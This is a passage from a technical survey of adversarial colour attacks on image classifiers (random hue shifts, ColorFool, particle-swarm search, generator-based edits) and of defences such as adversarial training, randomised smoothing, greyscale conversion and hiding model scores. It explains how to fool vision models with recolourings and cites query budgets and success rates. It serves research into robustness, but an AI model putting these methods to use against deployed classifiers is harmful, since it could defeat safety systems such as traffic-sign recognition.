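With few enough parameters, the attacker can skip the boundary search and try colour shifts at random. Hosseini and Poovendran do this with two numbers, one added to the hue of every pixel and one added to the saturation. They never change the HSV value channel. The attack makes up to N tries, numbered from 0, and on try i it does the following:

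1. Draw a hue shift from anywhere on the colour wheel.
2. Draw a saturation shift between −i/N and i/N.
3. Recolour the original image and submit it.
4. Stop if the label has changed.

On the first try, the attack changes only the hue and leaves the saturation unchanged. It then gradually widens the range of saturation shifts, which favours images whose colours are neither washed out nor garish.

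With N set to 1,000, the attack cut VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift was enough to get over 14% of the images misclassified, but the remaining images varied widely in how resistant they were. If every correctly classified image had had a 14% chance of being misclassified on each try, accuracy would have dropped to 5.7% after about 19 tries. Instead, 5.7% of the images were still classified correctly after all 1,000.

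A thousand tries cover a two-parameter space fairly thoroughly, since they would be enough for a grid of about 32 hues by 32 saturations, with neighbouring hues only 11° apart. A gradient could speed up the search, but it could find few colour shifts that the random search had missed.

However, having only two parameters limits what the attack can achieve. When Hosseini and Poovendran targeted a particular wrong label, the attack succeeded 35.4% of the time. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each image, so the random shifts could reach about three of them on average.

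### ColorFool: different limits for different regions

Random hues often give people green faces and meadows purple grass. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed ColorFool to avoid this while still searching at random. A segmentation network, which the attacker runs on their own computer, first divides the photograph into regions. ColorFool then works in CIELAB, where it keeps the lightness fixed and shifts the two colour coordinates by amounts that depend on the region:

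| Region | Permitted colours at full strength |
|---|---|
| People | No change |
| Vegetation | Between green and yellow |
| Sky and water | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | Any shift |

The attack computes the limits for vegetation, sky and water from the most extreme colours in each region, so that the whole region ends up in the permitted range. It must therefore shift an orange sunset towards blue, even though orange is a natural colour for a sky.

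On try n of N, ColorFool multiplies the random shifts by n/N, so early tries change the image only slightly. It stops as soon as the classifier's label changes and never needs scores. All the unrestricted regions share one shift, so the attack chooses at most eight numbers, two for each of the three restricted kinds of region and two for everything else.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested ColorFool on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without the limits, and ran the attack by Hosseini and Poovendran for comparison.

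| Target model | Hosseini and Poovendran | ColorFool without limits | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 94.8% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.1% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| AlexNet | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The limits lower the success rate by at most about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, ColorFool succeeded against the same three kinds of network at least 97.1% of the time. These rates count any change in the model's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. AlexNet classified only 51.7% of the unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, so some of the counted successes may have corrected a mistake.

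Luck seems to matter little for most images. Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the attack 500 times on each of thirteen photographs. On the photographs where it always succeeded, it typically needed few tries, and most runs on the same photograph ended with the same wrong label. Such a photograph probably has large ranges of colour that mislead the network in the same way, so a random search finds one easily.

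ColorFool did much worse on Inception-V3, a more resistant network. When Zhao and colleagues compared it with AdvCF, they gave ColorFool 500 tries, and it fooled the network on 60.2% of the photographs, compared with 88.7% for AdvCF. ColorFool also took 40 seconds per image, more than three times as long as AdvCF.

The limits don't guarantee natural-looking pictures either. ColorFool's ImageNet pictures scored 5.23 or 5.24 on an automatic measure of image quality, the same as the originals, but its pictures came last in Zhao and colleagues' user study.

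### A swarm of colour shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack and ColorFool don't use the results of failed tries to guide later ones. If the classifier returns scores, an attacker can tell which failed shifts came closest to fooling it and search near them. Jiang and colleagues do this for a uniform colour shift defined by three numbers, using particle swarm optimisation, a method that moves many candidate solutions around at once.

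Each particle is one colour shift. It has a position p, which holds the three numbers, and a velocity v, which is the change it makes in each round. The attack remembers the best position that each particle has found and the best that the whole swarm has found. In every round it updates each particle as follows:

v ← ωv + c₁r₁(particle's best − p) + c₂r₂(swarm's best − p)

p ← p + v

The first term keeps some of the particle's previous velocity, the second pulls the particle back towards its own best shift, and the third towards the swarm's best. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random draws between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues set both c₁ and c₂ to 2 and ω to 0.1, so the particles keep little of their previous velocity.

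For example, in the red channel alone, a particle might have a shift of 0.02 and a velocity of −0.01. Its own best shift is −0.01 and the swarm's best is −0.05. If r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.25, the new velocity is −0.001 − 0.03 − 0.035 = −0.066, and the particle moves to −0.046, close to the swarm's best.

A shift is better if it lowers the probability of the correct class, provided that the image stays similar enough to the original by three measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio must be at least 20 decibels, the structural similarity must be at least 0.9, and a distance computed by a neural network must stay within a limit. For a uniform RGB shift with no clipping, the 20-decibel minimum means a root-mean-square change of at most 0.1 per channel, about the same as the limit in ReColorAdv's RGB version.

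The main setting uses 200 particles and 20 rounds, which Jiang and colleagues count as 4,000 queries. Their pseudocode also scores the 200 starting positions, which would bring the total to 4,200. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled a ResNet-18 on 97.64% of images. Smaller budgets were less successful:

| Particles | Rounds | Queries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 86.73% |
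| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 90.15% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 92.08% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 97.64% |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 98.77% |
| 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 99.02% |

With the same query budget, a larger swarm did slightly better than more rounds. This suggests covering the space of colours well at the start matters at least as much as refining the best shifts.

An attacker could often use fewer queries. Jiang and colleagues point out that the attack keeps looking for the most damaging shift within its budget even after its first success. It also ranks any shift within the similarity limits above any shift outside them. An attacker can check these limits without the target model, so they could skip the query for every shift that breaks them.

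The success rate also depends on the similarity limits. On ImageNet, with shifts in CIELUV, it ranged from 85.82% under the strictest limits to 98.10% under the loosest. The attack also fooled an AlexNet on 85.77% of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, where it could adjust only one number, the shift in brightness.

Searching by queries is less practical with a physical object, because each query would need a new coloured filter in front of the camera. Jiang and colleagues therefore searched for the shift on a digital picture of a stop sign and then simulated a filter of that colour. The success rate was 90.21%, compared with 99.57% for purely digital attacks on traffic signs.

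### Is a swarm better than guessing?

Jiang and colleagues compare the swarm with random selection and with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the better candidates in each round. The genetic algorithm comes from Hu and Shi's *Adversarial Color Film*, a 2022 attack that simulates a coloured film in front of the camera.

| Search method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
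|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 97.64% | 98.09% | 99.57% | 96.51% |
| Genetic algorithm | 90.18% | 93.73% | 97.24% | 93.97% |
| Random selection | 59.07% | 62.24% | 67.71% | 68.90% |

The swarm also took less time than the genetic algorithm, at 3.17 minutes against 5.05 on CIFAR-10.

The comparison with random selection is much less informative, because Jiang and colleagues never state how many random shifts they tried per image. They call random selection's computing time "negligible" and print a dash where the other methods have a time in minutes. Four thousand random tries would need as many runs of the target model as the swarm does, which would take more than negligible time, so the random baseline must have had far fewer tries, perhaps only one.

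A random search with the full 4,000 queries would probably come much closer to the swarm's results. It would have only three parameters to search, one more than Hosseini and Poovendran's, and 4,000 points would fill a grid with about 16 values per channel. If the limits allow shifts of 0.1 in either direction, neighbouring values would be about 0.013 apart, or three of the 255 steps in an image file.

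Some of the random baseline's success may not be due to the colour shifts. The ResNet-18 mislabelled about 10% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the ImageNet model about 29% of unaltered photographs, and the published definition of the success rate doesn't exclude these images.

An attack using estimated gradients would be another natural comparison. At six queries per gradient, 4,000 queries would allow 666 steps, far more than most gradient attacks take. The swarm, however, starts from 200 places at once, which makes it less likely to get stuck. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) note in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of optimiser affects score-based attacks.

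### Why random search fails on AdvCF's curves

The results change when the colour map has many parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of AdvCF that draws the parameters of its colour curves uniformly from the allowed range instead of following the gradient. Against Inception-V3, this random version succeeded far less often than AdvCF under the same bound, even with ten times as many tries. Dividing the curves into more pieces, which helps AdvCF, made the random version worse.

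Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of parameters, which makes successful combinations harder to find. Another, more specific reason is that steep and flat pieces largely cancel out when an attacker draws each piece's slope independently, so the curve stays close to the straight line that leaves the image unchanged. With ε = 16, a random curve of 8 pieces typically moves a mid-grey value by about 0.09. With 64 pieces the typical move is only 0.03, although the bound allows shifts of up to 0.60 for some values. The strongest curves need long runs of steep pieces followed by long runs of flat ones, which independent draws almost never produce.

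A gradient-based attack finds such runs easily because the gradient gives a direction for every piece at once. If many pixel values should rise, the attack steepens together all the pieces that can raise them.

The test therefore shows that random search fails when the attacker draws many parameters independently, but other random searches may do better. ColorFool and Hosseini and Poovendran's attack draw only a few numbers, each of which changes the colour of a large area. Natural Color Fool draws whole palettes from real photographs. Zhao and colleagues also did not combine their curves with estimated gradients. Central differences would allow AdvCF to run without the weights, though they would take 384 queries per step, and a noisier estimate from fewer queries might be enough.

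### Fewer queries with image generators

In 2026, researchers reduced the number of queries by searching among the pictures an image generator can produce. These attacks can change more than colour, but they use queries in the same ways.

Chen and colleagues use a diffusion model, as the transfer attacks in the previous section do, but they query the target instead of following a substitute's gradient. At each step of rebuilding the photograph, they adjust its compressed representation using NES or one of five other score-based methods. With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%. The strongest transfer attack reduced it to 17.7% and produced less realistic images by a standard automatic measure.

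They save further queries by changing the text prompt that guides the diffusion model. One version uses a single extra query per step to find the strongest wrong class and steers the picture slightly towards it. This lowered accuracy by another 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the search method, but it can introduce features of the wrong class, in which case the classifier is arguably no longer wrong. A second version searches for a small change to the original prompt, which preserves the picture better but takes more queries.

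Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, use written instructions instead of numerical parameters. In each round, a language model given the photograph proposes three edits: a new background, a change of weather or atmosphere, and a change of the object's material or colour. An image editor makes them, and the attack queries the target to measure the margin of each result. The language model then writes more specific versions of the most damaging edit, and the attack also tries combinations of edits, keeping those that work better. When an image fools the target, the language model checks that the main object is still the same and the edit looks plausible.

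Song and colleagues allowed at most 100 queries per image. Their attack succeeded more often than four earlier query-based attacks did on each of the eight classifiers they tested. On ResNet-50, the best of the earlier attacks succeeded 82.6% of the time. The success rates cover all three kinds of edit, so they don't show how often a colour change alone would have succeeded.

The attack needs few queries because the language model and the editor have learned what photographs look like. An instruction such as "make the car matt green" changes thousands of pixel values in a coordinated way, whereas a random change to thousands of pixel or grid values is usually meaningless. Some instructions also worked on other photographs of the same class, so an attacker could reuse them and use even fewer queries on each new image.

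## Defences: retraining, removing colour and hiding the model

Many kinds of colour attack succeed because classifiers with ordinary training misclassify many recoloured images. The most direct defence is to train the classifier further to remove these errors.

### Retraining on recoloured images

In the simplest form of retraining, the model's owner recolours training images at random, keeps their correct labels and trains on them alongside the originals. Hosseini and Poovendran did this with a VGG16, drawing hue shifts from the whole colour wheel and saturation shifts from −1 to 1. When they attacked it with a random search of up to 1,000 tries per image, the retrained network kept 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary one. Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.6% to 89.9%.

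Jiang and colleagues gained much less from similar training, which reduced their particle swarm attack's success rate against a ResNet-18 only from 97.64% to 90.78%. This may be because the attack can change brightness as well as hue and saturation, and uses the model's scores to guide its search. Jiang and colleagues may also have recoloured the training images less strongly.

Adversarial training uses worst-case changes instead of random ones. At each step the program attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Laidlaw and Feizi trained an already trained ResNet-32 for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data) on batches that were half original images and half ReColorAdv images. Accuracy under ReColorAdv in CIELUV rose from 3.0% to 45.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.2% to 88.7%. Zhao and colleagues trained a network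 against AdvCF with ε = 8 and raised its accuracy under that attack from 7.1% to 54.0%. The retrained network's accuracy under attack fell as they raised ε or divided the curves into more pieces.

### Why the protection carries over so unevenly

Zhao and colleagues also tested each model against attacks it had not trained on. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | AdvCF | ColorFool | ReColorAdv | Per-pixel changes |
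|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| On per-pixel changes | 86.7% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% | 49.6% |
| On AdvCF | 87.2% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

Training against AdvCF helped a great deal against ColorFool, slightly against ReColorAdv and not at all against per-pixel changes. Training on per-pixel changes worked better against ReColorAdv than training on another colour attack did.

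Laidlaw and Feizi found the same thing more strikingly. Their comparison includes TRADES, a training method designed to defend against per-pixel changes. It balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. The last column combines ReColorAdv, per-pixel changes and stAdv, the older attack that changes the positions of pixels.

| Training | No attack | ReColorAdv, RGB | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | Per-pixel changes | All three attacks |
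|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| On per-pixel changes | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 2.2% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 5.7% |

A model trained with TRADES resisted ReColorAdv better than a ResNet-32 trained on ReColorAdv itself. The TRADES model was apparently a WideResNet, a larger network, which may account for part of its lead. But a ResNet-32 trained on per-pixel changes also resisted ReColorAdv better than the one trained on ReColorAdv.

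This may be because a per-pixel attack can exploit every gradient entry at once, so training against it shrinks the entries overall. Any other small change, including a recolouring, then has less gradient to exploit. ReColorAdv's RGB limit of 0.1 is only about three times the usual per-pixel limit, so the larger limit helps it little.

Training on recolourings constrains the model much less than training on per-pixel changes. Large gradients of opposite sign can cancel under a colour map, so training can leave them in place, and a per-pixel attack can then exploit them. This would explain why accuracy under per-pixel changes was only 5.5% after training on AdvCF and 5.7% after training on ReColorAdv.

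The argument holds only for small changes. ColorFool can turn a red car blue, and with ε = 8 AdvCF can move some colour values by nearly half their range. The gradient at the original image poorly predicts the effect of such large changes. Hosseini and Poovendran tested a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on per-pixel changes, and its accuracy was only 8.4% under random hue and saturation shifts. Bhattad and colleagues made cAdv images on an ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 mislabelled 12.5% of them, and an ordinary ResNet-152 mislabelled 14.1%.

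Training on per-pixel changes may even make a model more dependent on colour. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hue of ImageNet photographs by ten angles, including zero. Across these angles, an ordinary ResNet-34 averaged 61.8% accuracy and one trained on per-pixel changes averaged 50.6%. On greyscale photographs, they scored 62.4% and 49.5%. Some of this gap is probably unrelated to colour, because per-pixel training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs too. The per-pixel-trained model also relied on shape over texture more than any other model they tested, so a model can rely on shape and still depend on colour.

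They had more success with a network that learned partly from the outputs of a second network, which had seen only recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness and ignores colour. This model averaged 65.4% across the hue rotations. Learning from a network that had seen only outlines worked slightly better, at 66.1%. Both models lost a few points on unaltered photographs. Nobody chose these rotations to mislead a particular model, so the results are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

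### Training on several changes at once

If each kind of training leaves gaps, an owner can try combining them. Hsiung and colleagues apply in sequence hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and per-pixel attacks to each training image. Training from scratch this way was unstable, so they started from models already hardened against per-pixel changes. The ImageNet version took about three days on 64 graphics processors. The table gives its accuracy under increasingly broad attacks.

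| Training of ResNet-50 | No attack | Hue | Hue and saturation | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| Per-pixel changes | 62.4% | 38.1% | 33.9% | 2.8% |
| Combined | 60.0% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 11.8% |

Combined training made the model far less sensitive to hue, but also 16 points less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy under the hue attack was therefore practically the same as the ordinary model's, so the training would not have helped an owner worried only about hue. Combined training worked better on CIFAR-10. Under all the changes except the per-pixel one, the combined model had 66.6% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the ordinary model, though it was 13 points less accurate on unaltered images.

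Combined training also reduces resistance to ordinary pixel attacks. On the ImageNet leaderboard of *CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for combined attacks, the model with combined training kept 20.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on per-pixel changes alone.

When Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 on ReColorAdv and per-pixel changes together, it was only 19.5% accurate under ReColorAdv, less than half as accurate as one trained on ReColorAdv alone. Unlike Hsiung and colleagues, they started from an ordinary model, and 50 epochs may have been too few for it to learn to resist such a strong combination.

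Some models need colour to do their tasks. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) concerns robot-control models, which can lose the ability to tell colours apart when developers train them to cope with changes of lighting. Its remedy, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness widely during training but keeps the hue fixed. On a task that depended on colour, a robot model trained this way succeeded 88.8% of the time under a spotlight attack, compared with 45.0% when brightness and saturation varied less in training. Because the hue never varies in training, this method offers no obvious protection against an attacker who shifts it.

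### Guarantees for simple colour changes

A retrained model is tested only against particular attacks, so a stronger one may still succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label.

The main technique is randomised smoothing. For brightness, the defender adds many random shifts to the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the votes and no other label wins more than q, the result cannot change under any brightness shift smaller than

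(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the limit is about 0.128. In practice the defender has to estimate p and q from a finite number of copies and allow for the error.

The proof works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift, as long as no colour value reaches 0 or 1. The attacker's shift therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve. Researchers call changes that combine in this way resolvable. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends such guarantees to combinations of resolvable changes by proving a limit on how fast the smoothed model's output can vary with those changes' parameters.

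The older form of smoothing, which adds separate noise to each pixel, would not work here. *TSS* (2020) points out that changes of brightness or contrast are too large for it when measured pixel by pixel. On a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, a brightness shift of 0.1 moves a 224 by 224 image an L2 distance of about 39. Even if 99.9% of the noisy copies received the same label, certifying that distance would take noise with a standard deviation of more than 12. Guarantees for pixel changes don't carry over to colour changes either. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies the image fingerprints that services use to recognise known pictures, limits its guarantee to small additive changes.

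AdvCF's curves are not resolvable, because applying one curve after another generally produces bends in new places. ReColorAdv's grid has the same problem. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to non-resolvable changes, for which earlier methods could not certify robustness at scale.

### Removing colour

Converting images to greyscale gave little protection against a colour attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with the conversion built in, and ReColorAdv cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%, compared with 3.0% for the colour model under attack. Adversarial training raised the greyscale model's accuracy under attack to 38.9%, still below the 45.8% of the equivalent colour model.

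Greyscale conversion fails against ReColorAdv because the attack also changes brightness. The usual formula for a grey value is about 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue. A red berry (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and a green leaf (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) both become a grey of about 0.38. ReColorAdv can raise all three values of the red by 0.1 and lower those of the green by 0.1. The greys then become about 0.48 and 0.28, which creates an edge where the greyscale picture had none. The formula is also easy to differentiate, so the attacker can backpropagate through it to find the recolouring that most misleads the classifier after the conversion.

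Greyscale looked much more effective in the AdvCF tests by Zhao and colleagues. They made adversarial images using Inception-V3, converted them to greyscale and classified them with ResNet-50. The conversion undid more of the colour attacks' successes than of the pixel attacks'. The attacker had not optimised for either the conversion or ResNet-50. ColorFool and cAdv keep lightness fixed, so their images are almost the same as the originals once both are converted to greyscale. ReColorAdv survived the conversion best, probably because, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, it relies more on brightness.

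The two experiments therefore measure different things. Converting an image to greyscale can remove a colour shift if the attacker didn't know about the conversion, but an attacker who does know can change the brightness instead.

### Compression, filtering and recolouring

Other defences keep the image's colour but remove fine noise, which a uniform tint doesn't contain. Jiang and colleagues compared their uniform colour shift with PGD on ImageNet after four kinds of image processing. The first two columns of results are attack success rates.

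| Processing | Colour shift | PGD | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.51% | 97.95% | 70.86% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 95.49% | 91.55% | 68.74% |
| 3 × 3 median filter | 93.40% | 83.10% | 69.53% |
| Super-resolution network | 93.80% | 81.69% | 66.30% |
| Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model | 94.02% | 65.93% | 67.19% |

None of these clean-up steps lowered the colour shift's success by more than about three points. Those that use diffusion models may even make things worse. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) tested such steps on recoloured ImageNet photographs and found that the diffusion-based ones were more sensitive to colour changes than the others.

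cAdv's less uniform colours are easier to disrupt. After JPEG compression at the same quality, Bhattad and colleagues found that 38% to 52% of its images still fooled the network, depending on how many clusters supplied the colour hints. Only 12% to 18% of the images from three older attacks did. Because the swarm keeps searching after its first success, its images may also end up further from the decision boundary and have more to lose before the label recovers.

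Detectors built for pixel noise also miss many colour shifts. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, one that examines how an image's internal features cluster identified 91.67% of PGD images but only 40.16% of those made by their colour-shift attack.

They also tried defences aimed at colour. Reducing each channel of CIFAR-10 images from 8 bits to 4 left the attack's success rate at 96.00%. Adding a random colour shift of up to 0.1 before classification lowered it to 85.49%. A shift of up to 0.2 lowered it to 76.59% but also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 90.05% to 69.05%.

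Their most successful defence converts each image to greyscale and then recolours it with DDColor, a colourisation network. They also trained the classifier on colour-shifted images to help it cope with the recoloured ones. With a DDColor network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate fell from 97.64% to 8.24%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only to 88.30%. When they trained DDColor on a different dataset, such as ImageNet, accuracy fell to 79.66%.

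On CIFAR-100, the defended model mislabelled about 34% of unaltered images, yet the reported success rate after recolouring was 10.57%. The rate therefore can't include every mislabelled image, and probably leaves out those the model would have got wrong anyway.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the swarm search included the defence. Jiang and colleagues don't say that it did, and they describe the defence as processing applied to finished attack images. If they found the colour shifts using the undefended model, the result resembles Zhao and colleagues' greyscale test and probably overstates how well the defence protects the model.

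Finding a colour shift that works despite the defence would still be harder than finding one without it. A uniform shift changes every grey value by the same amount, apart from clipping, so the attacker could usefully adjust only one number instead of three. That might be enough for some images, since brightness shifts alone fooled a network on most greyscale digits. ReColorAdv would have more freedom, because it can lighten some colours and darken others. An attacker with the weights could also backpropagate through the defence's colourisation network, as cAdv already does through its own colourisation network.

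### Hiding the model

An owner can also leave the model unchanged and restrict what outsiders learn about it. How well this works depends on how the attacker searches for an adversarial colour shift.

| Measure | Exact gradient | Substitute model | Search using scores | Search using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights | Blocked | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Return only the top label | Unaffected if the weights are public | Unaffected | Blocked | Unaffected |
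| Limit queries | Unaffected if the weights are public | Almost unaffected | Slower, especially with many parameters | Slower, but some images fail at once |

Withholding the weights stops ReColorAdv, AdvCF and cAdv in their standard form. The owner of a private service gives up nothing by doing this, but it offers little protection if the model is a lightly adapted copy of a published one. Attackers can also craft their images on a substitute model, which lowers AdvCF's success rate considerably but still leaves it a significant threat.

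Returning labels instead of scores blocks the particle swarm attack, which ranks its colour shifts by the probability of the correct class. It also prevents the attacker from estimating gradients by comparing scores. However, honest users can no longer see how confident the model is. Random searches such as ColorFool are unaffected because they never use the scores.

Query limits most hinder attacks that use flexible colour maps. Even a generous limit prevents an attacker from measuring the gradient of ReColorAdv's grid, while a uniform shift needs only a few queries per step. The swarm attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on most images with 1,000 queries, and for some images a single random hue is enough. A limit strict enough to stop these attacks would make many services unusable, and an attacker could get round it by using several accounts.

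An owner can keep the image processing secret as well as the weights. A hidden greyscale step may stop many adversarial images made on a substitute model from working, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' test. It is much less useful against an attacker who can query the service, because every reply reflects the conversion, so the attacker can search for images that work despite it without knowing it exists.
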